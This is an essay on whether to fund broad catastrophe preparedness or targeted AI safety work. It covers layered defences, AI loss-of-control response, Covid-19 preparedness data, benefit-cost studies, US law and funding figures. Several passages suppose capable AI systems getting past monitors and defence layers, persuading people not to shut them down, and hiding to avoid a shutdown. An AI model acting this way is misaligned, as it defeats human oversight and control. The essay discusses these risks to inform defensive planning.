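Suppose 90% of dangerous AI systems are fairly weak and get past any given layer 10% of the time, while the other 10% are very capable and get past any given layer 90% of the time. Averaged over all systems, each layer fails 18% of the time. A planner who treated the layers as independent would estimate the chance that all three fail at 0.18³, or about 0.6%. The true figure is 0.9 × 0.1³ + 0.1 × 0.9³, or about 7.4%, nearly 13 times as high. Most of the systems that get past the first two layers are very capable, so the last layer fails against 82% of those that reach it.

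The problem is less severe for an engineered virus. A terrorist can choose a virus that existing vaccines don't stop and routine tests don't detect, which weakens several defences in advance. The virus may evolve after its release, but it can't study the government's plans or devise a way around a new quarantine rule.

OscarD answers his own objection by noting that even a layer that probably won't stop an attack may delay the attacker, make the attack harder, or reveal that it is under way. A military outpost is useful if its soldiers hold up an invading army for a day and radio the capital before they retreat. But a warning only helps if another layer is ready to act on it. OpenAI's security alert of 27 June 2026 gave its staff a chance to act, but they let the test continue.

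The layers should therefore fail for different reasons if they are to be worth their cost against a capable AI. A second software monitor built on the same model as the first may miss the same behaviour. A switch that a person turns by hand will not fail because of a software bug, although an AI might still persuade someone not to turn it. OscarD thinks that layers with even a small chance of blocking an attack can be very useful if they are independent enough. He also worries that safety researchers will build many minor defences because aligning a very capable AI seems too hard, even though somebody eventually has to solve that problem.

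### Lesser AI disasters

Most of the ways AI could cause a disaster fall far short of a takeover. The faulty grid agent described earlier could cause many deaths, but it doesn't try to seize power or stop engineers from disconnecting it. The RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) warns that disruptive and damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of life. If so, governments will use their ordinary response capacity against AI disasters fairly often, even without a takeover.

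Some governments and researchers already treat AI this way. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) examines how well the US government could detect and respond to AI threats. It borrows methods from counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning, where people also prepare without knowing exactly what will happen or when.

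In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) divides incidents in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control into those where regaining control would be extremely costly and those where it would be impossible. By definition, a response plan is useless for the second kind, so the only remedy is to make such incidents less likely beforehand. He suggests, among other things, making sure that people can always shut down power stations physically, with no way for a cyberattack to override them.

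For cases where people can regain control but with heavy losses, Gruetzemacher distinguishes accidents from adversaries. In an accident, such as many trading programs triggering one another, an automatic circuit breaker can stop the systems long enough for people to find the fault. Stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall very fast, so he thinks governments could introduce similar measures for AI with fairly little political opposition. Against an adversary, officials would escalate in steps, from isolating one system to disconnecting networks and finally cutting power on a huge scale. They would have to keep each measure in place until they were confident that the AI could not start again.

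The final step would itself be a catastrophe, so general disaster preparedness can help even against a hostile AI. Suppose a national shutdown would kill 5 million people, and that without it an AI system has a probability q of killing 50 million. If the shutdown is certain to work, it saves lives on average only when q is above 10%. If the government has stored enough food, medicine and fuel to keep deaths from the shutdown to 500,000, that threshold falls to 1%. Officials could then act on much weaker evidence, which may be all they have early in an incident. Gruetzemacher argues for preparing food supplies and backup power partly for this reason. He adds that a credible threat of shutdown might deter an AI from attempting a takeover. This is more speculative, because the same threat might lead the AI to hide more carefully.

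The argument relies on people noticing the problem in time, and Gruetzemacher leaves detection out of his framework. In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response. They also warn that ordinary cybersecurity tools may be insufficient, and that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. Filling these gaps requires advances in technical research as well as better plans.

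Lesser disasters can also make extinction more likely by weakening people's defences against the next threat. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues illustrate this with the Tenerife air disaster, the deadliest accident in aviation history. A terrorist attack at one airport diverted planes to another, which became so crowded that planes had to taxi on the runway, where two collided. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins likewise consider most global catastrophes unlikely to cause extinction alone but more dangerous in combination. If a first catastrophe raised each of c, g and e in the earlier example by half, the risk from the second threat would rise from 1% to about 3.4%. A government that recovers quickly from the first catastrophe shortens the time during which people are more vulnerable to the next.

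### No place is safe from everything

If resilience means that some people survive somewhere, it matters whether any country is well placed to survive every kind of catastrophe. In *No Place to Hide?*, Jehn, Rössler and colleagues (2026) reviewed 152 documents on what makes places resilient and found no place that is resilient to all three kinds of catastrophe they covered. These were catastrophes that block sunlight, such as a nuclear war or a huge volcanic eruption; those that destroy infrastructure across a continent or more, such as a massive cyberattack or solar storm; and pandemics.

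Australia came closest. It grows a lot of food, lies far from most likely nuclear targets and can close its borders. But it imports much of its fuel, medicine and fertiliser, and its alliance with the United States could make it a target. It may also have done so well partly because a small group of researchers has focused on Australia and New Zealand. Jehn and colleagues counted how often documents named a country as resilient and added countries they thought had the right features, so they present the result as an illustration rather than a ranking.

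The evidence on islands is strongest for pandemics. During Covid-19, islands had 64.8 excess deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 194.3 elsewhere, although they generally scored worse on measures of health security. Places that tried to keep the virus out or eliminate it, many of them islands, had slightly fewer deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021. The countries compared are very different, so closed borders may not explain the whole gap. Islands would fare worse against a stealth pathogen that arrived before anyone knew to close the border.

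Features that protect a country from one catastrophe can make another worse. An island that can shut out a virus is also far from help when its power grid fails. A country with a large industrial base could switch some factories to making food if crops failed, but those factories probably depend on digital systems that a cyberattack could disable. After Russian cyberattacks, Ukrainian engineers could run their older grid by hand, which is harder with a more modern one. High-yield farms build up a bigger food reserve in normal times, but their harvests fall further if fertiliser stops arriving. Advice to prepare for all hazards is therefore incomplete, because planners still have to decide which hazards matter most.

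Some measures involve few such conflicts. Jehn and colleagues found that competent and democratic government, low inequality, low corruption and trust between citizens appeared to help against every kind of catastrophe they studied. They included any factor that even one document linked to resilience, whether the evidence was data, a model or theory, so the review gives little idea of how large the benefits are. It also doesn't cover AI takeover. Australia's distance from other countries helps protect it against a virus that travellers carry, but an AI could reach it through a cable. Jehn and colleagues conclude that prevention is always preferable to resilience, though they note that nobody can yet prevent a volcanic eruption.

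Better government might strengthen all three defence layers. If it lowered c, g and e by a tenth each, p would fall by 27%, and if it did so for every threat, the total risk would fall by about the same proportion. With two threats of 1% each, that removes 0.54 percentage points of risk, slightly more than the 0.5 points from halving one of them. But if one threat accounts for 1.9% and the other for 0.1%, halving the larger one removes 0.95 points, while the general improvement still removes 0.54. Which measure is better depends on how concentrated the risk is and what each measure costs. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider it important, but don't settle, whether the next unit of effort would do most good against a single threat, a group of similar threats, or a risk factor such as war.

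## What general disaster preparedness has achieved

If better government strengthens every defence layer, countries that prepared well should have suffered less in past disasters. This is hard to check, because preparation can fail at several points. A government may plan for supplies but never buy them, or buy them and hand them out too late. Even when a response goes well, researchers can only estimate the deaths it prevented. Covid-19 is the best test available, because it reached almost every country within months and researchers had scored those countries' preparedness shortly before it began.

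### Preparedness scores and Covid-19 deaths

The Nuclear Threat Initiative and Johns Hopkins University published the Global Health Security Index in October 2019. It scores 195 countries out of 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, their health systems, their compliance with international norms and their vulnerability to biological threats. The United States came first and the United Kingdom second, and both then suffered heavily in the COVID-19 pandemic. New Zealand ranked 35th, yet *Saving millions of lives but some resources squandered* reports that it had fewer deaths than in a normal year.

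The early studies were discouraging. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared the index, and a similar set of scores from outside evaluations, with deaths per million people up to 1 July 2020. The two sets of scores agreed closely (r = 0.82), but both correlated weakly with deaths. The correlation was 0.31 for the index, which therefore accounted for about 10% of the variation in deaths (0.31²), and 0.37 for the outside evaluations. Countries with higher scores also tended to report more deaths, when better preparedness should have meant fewer. According to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, most published tests found that the index had failed.

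The result depends partly on the date. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that in the major EU countries and the United Kingdom, higher scores went with more deaths per person early in the pandemic (r = 0.52). By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 higher scores went with fewer deaths (r = −0.55). One plausible explanation is that the virus arrived early in rich countries with many international travellers, which also tend to score well, and that their capacity took time to have an effect. The July 2021 correlation may also partly reflect how well countries were vaccinating people by then.

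Countries also differ in the share of their deaths they record. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* cites estimates that the world detected only 7% of infections and that true deaths were at least three times the reported number. If, for example, a well-prepared country has 1,000 deaths per million people and records 90% of them, while a badly prepared one has 2,000 and records 30%, the official figures are 900 and 600. The well-prepared country's reported death rate is then 50% higher, although its true rate is half the other country's.

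Age creates a similar distortion. If a virus kills 5% of infected people over 70 and 0.1% of everyone else, a country where 15% of people are over 70 loses 0.84% of those infected. A country where only 3% are over 70 loses 0.25%, even if its hospitals are no better. Rich countries have older populations and higher preparedness scores, so comparing death rates without adjusting for age makes preparedness look harmful.

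Studies that correct for both problems are more favourable to the index, but their results differ. *Pandemic preparedness improves…* adjusts for incomplete data and age, and finds about 10% fewer deaths at day 300 for every 10% increase in the index. The confidence interval touches zero, so the true effect could be nil. Ledesma and colleagues (2023) compared excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times, in about 180 countries. After adjusting for age, they found lower mortality in countries with higher scores. Several of these researchers had helped create or run the index, so independent confirmation would be useful.

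The COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators (2022), in *The Lancet*, reached a less favourable result. They estimated infections in 177 countries up to September 2021, including unrecorded ones. Preparedness scores had no meaningful association with infection rates or, after adjustment for age and other factors, with the share of infected people who died, but countries whose people trusted their government and each other had fewer infections.

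Together, these studies make it unlikely that preparation was harmful, but they don't establish whether it prevented few deaths or many. The index also measures what a country could do more than what its leaders did, and a government with excellent laboratories can still be slow to act on their results. For this reason, *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* treats the index as a measure of baseline capacity.

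### The UK Covid-19 Inquiry

The United Kingdom had a high score and many written plans, but it recorded more than 235,000 deaths involving Covid-19 by the end of 2023. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom* (2024) examines the failures before the virus arrived. Pulse Today's *Overrun health service had no chance of coping with pandemic* reports that the Inquiry found the UK's four governments had planned for the wrong pandemic because they focused too narrowly on influenza. The Inquiry also found flawed risk assessment, a lack of leadership and coordination, and a failure to learn from earlier outbreaks and exercises.

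Officials had based their plans on "reasonable worst-case scenarios", which were severe but plausible versions of each hazard. These scenarios allowed for hundreds of thousands of deaths from pandemic influenza but at most a few hundred from a newly emerging disease. The government had identified the risk of a new disease but prepared badly for it because it expected so little harm. In 2016 health officials rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, and saw a need for more work on quarantine, but the government had done little about it by 2020.

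People who favour an all-hazards approach can reasonably cite this as a failure of narrow planning. A plan built around needs that different pandemics share, such as contact tracing and protective clothing, would have depended less on guessing which virus would come. But Britain also had a national risk assessment and a general system for civil emergencies, and the Inquiry criticised those too, so the case is evidence against planning for a single scenario but only weak evidence that an all-hazards approach works.

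The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Report and Recommendations In Brief* nevertheless calls for a much simpler planning system and an assessment of a wider range of risks. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning* reports that the Inquiry's chair, Heather Hallett, also wants an independent statutory body responsible for preparedness. She says that better processes might have avoided some of the deaths and costs. Her claim includes no figure, and it would be hard to make a more precise one from the history of a single country.

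### Vaccines and the research behind them

The benefit of vaccines is easier to estimate, because clinical trials measured how well they worked. Watson and colleagues (2022) fitted a model of transmission to excess deaths in 185 countries and ran it again without vaccines. They estimated that vaccination prevented 19.8 million deaths in its first year, or 63% of the deaths that would otherwise have occurred. They assumed that people and governments would have behaved much the same without vaccines, although many would probably have kept restrictions for longer.

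Ioannidis and colleagues (2025) estimated a much lower figure, about 2.5 million deaths prevented between 2020 and 2024. They assumed a lower risk of death from infection, among other differences. The estimates differ by a factor of nearly eight, but even the lower one implies a very large benefit.

Much of the research behind these vaccines was older than the pandemic. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed that a chemical change to messenger RNA, the molecule that carries instructions for making proteins, made it much less likely to set off a harmful immune reaction. Later, scientists studying MERS found how to hold a coronavirus's spike protein in the shape that best trains the immune system. Pfizer and Moderna used both discoveries. The MERS work was object-level research, while the messenger RNA work could help against many diseases. The vaccines are therefore strong evidence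 for the value of research, but mixed evidence for favoring narrow work over broad work.

Policy also mattered. Governments paid for factories and ordered doses before the trials had finished, so companies could start production early. Without those contracts, the same discoveries would have saved fewer people.

Comparing this success with the average preparedness programme would also be a mistake, since people choose the Covid-19 vaccines as an example because they worked. Researchers had already spent more than three decades looking for an HIV vaccine without producing an approved one, and a fair estimate of what research achieves has to include the cost of such efforts. The figures also measure different things. Watson and colleagues compare the world with one that had no Covid-19 vaccines at all, whereas the studies of the index compare countries that were somewhat better or worse prepared,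 and neither comparison shows what another million dollars would have achieved.

### Why one pandemic cannot settle the question

The nearly 200 countries all faced the same virus, so comparing them can show which preparations worked against Covid-19 but provides little evidence about other kinds of disaster. Because the pandemic left power stations, water pumps and food supplies largely intact, it hardly tested the plans for feeding people and restoring infrastructure that make up much of cross-cutting policy. It also tested nothing that would help against a hostile AI system.

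Studies of pandemics also miss the outbreaks that health workers stop early. In 2003 they contained SARS, a coronavirus disease with a higher fatality rate than Covid-19, after about 8,000 cases and 800 deaths. They had no vaccine and relied on isolation, contact tracing and quarantine. These measures were enough because SARS patients were most infectious after they fell ill, which made the disease easier to stop than Covid-19. Studying only one of the two outbreaks would therefore give a misleading estimate of how well the measures work, too low from Covid-19 and too high from SARS.

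### Benefit-cost studies of disaster mitigation

Evidence on floods, storms and earthquakes is much better, because they happen often. A benefit-cost ratio compares the losses that a measure should prevent with its price:

BCR = [Σ p × (L₀ − L₁) / (1 + r)ᵗ] ÷ C

Here p is the chance of the disaster in each year, L₀ and L₁ are the losses without and with the measure, r is the rate at which analysts discount later benefits, t is the year and C is the cost. Suppose a builder spends $10,000 to raise a new house above flood level. The chance of a flood is 1% each year, and raising the house cuts the damage from $200,000 to $20,000, so it prevents $1,800 of expected damage a year. At a discount rate of 3%, the damage prevented over 75 years is worth about $53,000, which gives a ratio of 5.3. At 7%, the ratio falls to 2.6.

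*Natural Hazard Mitigation Saves* (National Institute of Building Sciences, 2019) estimated that US federal mitigation grants save about $6 for every dollar spent, including $7 for river floods and $3 for earthquakes. It estimated that adopting modern building codes saves about $11 per dollar. These savings include avoided deaths, injuries and business interruptions as well as avoided damage to buildings. FEMA, which awards many of the grants, helped pay for the study.

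Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared US counties' spending on preparedness with the damage they suffered later, rather than modelling buildings, and estimated that each dollar prevented about $15 of damage. The estimate reflects what happened in practice, but counties that prepare may differ from others in ways the data don't show. Healy and Malhotra also found that voters reward politicians for disaster relief but not for preparedness, which helps explain why governments underinvest in it.

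These results strongly support spending more on familiar disasters, but they don't transfer easily to an AI catastrophe or an engineered pandemic. Engineers can estimate p for a river from decades of water levels, and they know what a metre of water does to a house. If they knew only that p for the house was between 0.01% and 1%, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.05 to 5.3, which is too wide a range to show whether to build. Nobody has enough experience of AI disasters to say how much a particular safeguard would reduce the damage. A terrorist or a hostile AI agent might also look for a way around the safeguard, a problem that flood engineers don't face with a river.

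Advocates sometimes ignore this difficulty. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats*, which argues for the US catastrophe bill, compares the $16 trillion that Covid-19 cost the United States with the $65 billion that the White House wanted to spend to help prevent the next pandemic. This isn't a benefit-cost ratio, because it leaves out how much the $65 billion would reduce the risk. The spending would break even if it cut the chance of an equally costly pandemic by about 0.4 percentage points. That seems achievable, but the comparison provides no evidence that it is.

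### The US Act and what followed

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act is the clearest attempt so far to apply general preparedness to extreme risks. It requires the government to assess unfamiliar threats and develop practical steps against them, as Carson and Rogers had asked. The duties in the U.S. Code start with an assessment report to Congress, followed by a strategy, an exercise and a further report.

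| Duty | Deadline | Public record by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Report on global catastrophic and existential risk | 23 December 2023, then every ten years | RAND's supporting assessment, published in 2024 |
| Strategy for meeting basic needs, added to federal operational plans | None | No sign found |
| National exercise to test the strategy | One year after the strategy is added | No sign found |
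| Report to Congress on the strategy and the exercise | One year after the exercise | No sign found |

The missing deadline is a serious weakness because the periods that the U.S. Code sets for the exercise and the final report start only when the earlier step is complete. If officials never add the strategy to the federal plans, the exercise never becomes due. The government may have done some of this work without publishing it, since such plans can be sensitive.

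The version of the bill that senators introduced in June 2022 might have created more pressure. It required the president to set up an interagency committee on global catastrophic risk within 90 days, according to *Does anyone have any idea of how politically feasible it is*, a post on the EA Forum. The enacted law leaves coordination to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA, who also have to deal with hurricanes every year.

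*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), written for RAND, concluded that global catastrophic risk had been rising in recent years and would probably keep rising over the next decade. It projected constant or falling risk from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but found that human activities were increasing the risks from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The risk from AI also appeared to be rising, but the size of the increase was too uncertain to estimate.

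The quality of the evidence varies widely. Geologists can estimate from past eruptions that a supereruption happens about once every 15,000 years. Published estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century range from negligible to more than 80%. For AI, Willis and colleagues found little empirical evidence and little rigorous modelling. In the Act, Congress asked for estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, but their summary doesn't give one, which is honest given the limited evidence.

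For AI, their table of possible measures lists safer systems, a pause in development until safety protocols exist, human oversight, monitoring after release and the ability to withdraw a system that causes harm. Almost all of these are specific to AI. The table marks response and recovery as "not applicable" because it is uncertain how an AI catastrophe would unfold. RAND researchers had moved some way from this position by 2025, when Somani, Friedman and colleagues published proposals for emergency preparedness against a loss of control over AI.

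FEMA still writes separate annexes for particular hazards, including power outages and biological and nuclear or radiological incidents. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), the plan for FEMA's 2024 national exercise combined a large hurricane in Hawaii with cyberattacks in Guam that would worsen supply problems. Practising two disasters at once is useful, but the strategy required by the Act has to assume a far wider collapse.

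Meanwhile, the government has cut some of the capacity that such a strategy would need. The Act requires the strategy to cover public readiness alerts and information campaigns, but Bloomberg's *Trump's FEMA Abandons Programs to Prepare Americans for Disaster* (2026) reports that in September 2025 FEMA closed the division that helped individuals and communities prepare. FEMA's head, Cameron Hamilton, has told states to expect to handle most disasters without federal help. Yet a FEMA report quoted in *'Batshit Insane'*, an article on the left-leaning news site Common Dreams, describes state disaster agencies as "typically understaffed and underfunded". If a state can't manage a large flood alone, it won't be able to manage the collapse of several kinds of infrastructure.

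In September 2026 Hamilton also redefined emergency management as "the strategic coordination of emergency services to protect life, property ..." (quoted in Gardner 2026, *A Redefinition of "Emergency Management" Could Upend FEMA's Mission*). The definition doesn't include reducing risk before a disaster. A narrower mission might help FEMA do its remaining work better, but it makes the preparation the Act requires less likely.

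This shows that passing a law achieves only part of what its advocates want. The strategy might still work if officials wrote and funded it. A foundation that funds a campaign for such a law should also consider who will press for deadlines and budgets afterwards.

### Extreme risks within general programmes

Critics object that general programmes focus on ordinary disasters and leave out extreme or unfamiliar ones. A good example is the draft long-term briefing on hazards that New Zealand's government published in 2025. The National Hazards Board and two government departments prepared the briefing, which covered earthquakes, tsunamis, local volcanoes, severe weather and solar storms, and argued for reducing risks in advance instead of paying for recovery.

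In *New government document on hazards*, Wilson, Kerr and Boyd (2025) welcomed that argument but criticised the draft's omissions. The draft discussed the benefits of AI for managing risk but didn't adequately address AI catastrophes, such as cyberattacks, interference with nuclear weapons or a takeover using engineered pandemics. It omitted nuclear war and volcanic eruptions large enough to block sunlight around the world, although the 1815 eruption of Tambora caused crop failures and famines in several countries. It included pandemics, but they thought it neglected the most extreme ones.

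These are fair criticisms of a document about long-term hazards. The draft did recognise that disasters can trigger each other, and that New Zealand depends on vulnerable technology and concentrated supplies of computer chips. Some measures would help whether or not the government names the threat, such as preparations that suit both a nuclear and a volcanic winter. But a government that hasn't considered the loss of imported fuel after a nuclear war may not store enough to keep its farms running.

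Wilson and colleagues were commenting on a draft, and officials were still accepting submissions until 27 August 2025. Their article is therefore evidence of what a general hazards document missed at first, but not of what the final briefing contained.

The omissions may come from ordinary rules about which risks to include. Suppose planners leave out anything with less than a 1% chance of happening in the next five years. They would include a storm that has a 50% chance of happening each year and would kill 20 people, which amounts to 10 expected deaths a year. They would leave out an AI catastrophe that has a 0.01% chance each year and would kill a million people, although that amounts to 100 expected deaths a year. Nobody knows the real probability of such a catastrophe, but a rule based on likelihood alone would exclude it even if these figures were right.

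Defenders of general programmes can reply that better rules would solve this. Planners could be required to include every hazard that might kill more than a set share of the population, or explain in writing why they left it out. The US Act similarly requires a comprehensive list of potential catastrophic threats, including very unlikely ones, and names emerging technologies. The rule worked in that RAND assessed AI alongside volcanoes and asteroids.

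But listing a risk doesn't ensure that anyone prepares for it properly. British planners had listed new infectious diseases but expected far too few deaths from them. Willis and colleagues recommend that governments develop plans when the evidence on a risk is adequate, which could give AI low priority because the evidence is so poor. They partly address this by recommending that planners also adapt to uncertainties they can't resolve, and that a larger federal research programme reduce the others. For AI, that programme would have to include object-level research, since planners can't prepare hospitals or power companies for an AI failure until someone has worked out how it might affect them.

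## Where extra money and time make the most difference

The next million dollars usually achieves more in a field where good work is going unfunded. Effective altruists therefore give a lot of weight to neglectedness, meaning how little money and work a problem receives relative to its size. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, part of a career guide, argues that existential risks are neglected partly because future generations, who have a great deal to lose, can't vote or buy anything. This reason applies equally to catastrophe planning and AI testing, so a donor choosing between them needs to know how much money each already gets.

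### Where the boundary lies

Ord argues that broad interventions receive tens of thousands of times more funding than targeted ones. According to the EA Forum entry, which paraphrases his book, he concludes that even people who disagree somewhat about the merits of the two should favour targeted work.

Suppose the next dollar in a field does W/x units of good, where W is the field's importance and x is the money it already receives. If broad work is as important as targeted work but gets 20,000 times as much money, the next dollar does 20,000 times as much good in targeted work. Even if broad work were 100 times as important, the next dollar would still do 200 times as much good in targeted work.

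Ord's ratio of 20,000 suggests that he counts enormous categories such as education, health care and defence as broad work. If targeted work received $100 million a year, broad work would have to receive $2 trillion, and only categories like these are that large. Schools and hospitals may well help humanity handle its problems, but hardly any of their money pays for plans to feed people after a global catastrophe. So although Ord's comparison is a good argument against giving the next dollar to general education, it is a poor argument against giving it to catastrophe planning.

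Advocacy for catastrophe policy receives very little money by comparison. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, reports in *Reducing global risks* that six of its members and its Global Catastrophic Risks Fund gave $550,000 to launch Global Shield, the advocacy organisation that Sepasspour co-founded. Open Philanthropy's *Global Shield Global Catastrophic Risks Advocacy* records two further grants totalling $2.32 million over two years, for work that would begin in the United States and Australia. Together these come to $2.87 million.

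Work to prevent war can likewise seem well funded or neglected, depending on what is counted. Governments spend vast sums on diplomacy and defence, but Founders Pledge estimates that philanthropists give only $1–4 million a year to backchannel diplomacy involving the United States, in which retired officials and other experts meet unofficially. The smaller figure is more useful to someone considering a grant for such a meeting, provided that embassies don't already do the same job.

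The definition of technical research is just as flexible. It could include only outside researchers who study AI alignment, or every engineer who makes a commercial model more reliable. Defining one field broadly and the other narrowly largely determines the result of comparing them.

Money is also an imperfect measure of effort. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a set of notes by critics of the book, points out that two pandemic projects could each cost a million dollars and achieve very different amounts, yet by a purely financial measure they make the field less neglected to the same degree. A field with a large budget can therefore still have excellent opportunities if its existing projects are bad.

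### Who pays for what

Spending on AI safety has grown quickly. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites a Centre for Effective Altruism estimate that the whole field spent about $9 million in 2017. In 2025 a single adviser to donors, Longview Philanthropy, directed more than $60 million, over twice its 2024 figure, according to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. The total on Longview's website rose by another $177 million in the first half of 2026.

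Governments and companies pay for safety research too. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* describes a contribution to the Alignment Project, a fund that the UK AI Security Institute created. Individual projects typically get £50,000 to £1 million.

| | Philanthropic money | Company money | Government money |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI safety** | Longview: over $60 million in 2025. Macroscopic Ventures: $100 million planned for 2026. Survival and Flourishing Fund: $20–40 million planned for 2026 | OpenAI: $7.5 million to the Alignment Project. Internal safety work: no comparable total | Alignment Project: over £27 million, including OpenAI's contribution |
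| **Biosecurity** | An unknown share of the $1 billion that the OpenAI Foundation plans to give in 2026 | No comparable total | $65 billion proposed by the White House to help prevent the next pandemic |
| **Cross-cutting catastrophe policy** | Global Shield: $550,000, plus $2.32 million over two years | No comparable total | No separate total |

Adding these figures up would be a mistake. Longview directs other people's money, so another list might count the same gifts under the donors' names. Adding the Alignment Project's total to OpenAI's contribution would count $7.5 million twice. The White House figure was a proposal covering several years. Much of what protects people from an engineered virus, such as disease surveillance, is in the budget for ordinary public health. Some planned grants may also go to causes other than AI safety.

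The funding data also have large gaps. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* counts only public grants from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), and its author doesn't know how much the organisation gives to AI safety privately. AI companies employ many safety researchers, but training a model to follow instructions improves both the product and its safety, and there is no agreed way to divide the cost. Governments rarely separate catastrophe planning from the rest of emergency management. Grants to Global Shield are also hard to classify because Open Philanthropy placed them under both AI and biosecurity.

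Despite these problems, it is fairly clear that philanthropists give much more to AI safety than to advocacy for policy across many catastrophic risks. GCRI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience also work on such policy, but it would take many organisations of Global Shield's size to match Longview alone. This supports the mild claim that cross-cutting policy deserves more money. Whether the next dollar should go there rather than to AI testing depends on what advocates can do with the money.

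Founders Pledge reports that Global Shield hosted a summit in September 2024 on carrying out the 2022 US catastrophe law, and worked with Congress to mandate a review of plans for keeping the government running in an emergency. The review is better evidence of Global Shield's influence than the RAND assessment that followed the summit, which Founders Pledge also mentions, because that assessment resulted from the 2022 law. If the $550,000 grant raised the chance of the review by 10 percentage points, donors in effect paid $5.5 million for it. That could be good value if officials rewrite the plans, but the money would be wasted if they ignore the review. Founders Pledge helped to make the grant, so its assessment is not independent.

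### More money for AI safety

Far more money may soon be available for AI safety. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation's stake in the company was worth around $130 billion and that the foundation planned to give at least $1 billion during the year. It gave about $7.6 million in 2024. Only part of the $1 billion is for AI safety, because it also has to cover health research, jobs and community programmes, and some of the foundation's work on AI "resilience" concerns young users and natural disease outbreaks.

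*AI safety philanthropic capital*, a model of future giving, estimates $6.84 billion a year for strictly defined safety work. In its base case, the available money jumps in 2028 and comes only from the OpenAI Foundation's stake and the wealth of Anthropic's founders. The technology news site TNW describes a broader projection by Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe. She estimated the combined philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation and of Anthropic's founders and employees at roughly $370 billion, which would provide $37 billion a year for all causes if they gave away 10% annually.

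These projections depend on people who may change their minds and shares that may lose value. If AI companies' valuations halved, so would the assets behind the grants. TNW also notes that independent scrutiny of AI companies would depend on those companies' valuations.

A donor who expects money from new donors to arrive in 2028 has a reason to fund AI safety before then, when her grant is less likely to replace one that somebody else would have made. She also has a reason to support work that the new donors may avoid. A foundation whose wealth consists of AI shares might hesitate to campaign for a law that would lower their value, although OpenAI has called for mandatory regulation. This is a reason for independent donors to fund policy work, including work on laws that deal only with AI.

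### How long laws and discoveries take

Extra money can't help prevent a catastrophe if the work it funds produces results too late. The time needed varies enormously for both laws and research, though people often assume that one is faster than the other.

| Measure | Proposed or published | In use | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, on transparency and incident reporting by frontier AI developers | January 2025 | January 2026 | 1 year |
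| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2025 | 4 years 3 months |
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | April 2021 | December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system | 6 years 7 months or 7 years 3 months |
| Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's filters against dangerous requests | January 2025 | May 2025 | 4 months |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback, as used in ChatGPT | June 2017 | November 2022 | 5 years 5 months |
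| Chemically modified messenger RNA, as used in Covid-19 vaccines | 2005 | December 2020 | 15 years |

Some of the starting points could have been chosen differently. California's legislature had already passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which a senator introduced in February 2024 and the governor vetoed that September. Counting from its introduction, the state took almost two years to pass a law. In Europe, the original proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added them during negotiations, so the table overstates how long those rules took. The table also includes only laws that passed and discoveries that worked.

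Unfinished technical work can delay a law, as happened with the high-risk duties. These duties cover AI used for purposes such as hiring and the safe operation of electricity supplies, so they would probably apply to an agent like the one in the blackout example. They were due to start in August 2026 for most such systems. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports the delay to December 2027 and August 2028. One reason was that the technical standards that companies needed to show compliance weren't ready.

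A law that passes quickly can also be slow to take effect. Illinois has adopted AI audits that don't begin until 2028. The US catastrophe law passed about six months after senators introduced it, but the strategy it requires is not yet public.

Technical research shows a similar pattern. Anthropic could use its filters within months because it already had the models, computers and engineers. Vaccine developers needed years of other discoveries, then clinical trials, before modified messenger RNA was useful to patients. In these cases, the speed of a measure depended more on how much of the necessary work people had already done than on whether it was a law or a technique.

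### How long there is to act

Estimates of the time available differ by decades. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) estimates that the length of task AI systems can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate, going from a working day of 8 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes about eight doublings, or 32 to 36 months. The trend may slow, and an AI system that succeeds at such tasks only half the time is still unreliable.

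*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports much later dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The median forecast is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with strong forecasting records. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the experts gave a median probability of 80%. The experts' figures imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), although medians from a panel don't combine exactly.

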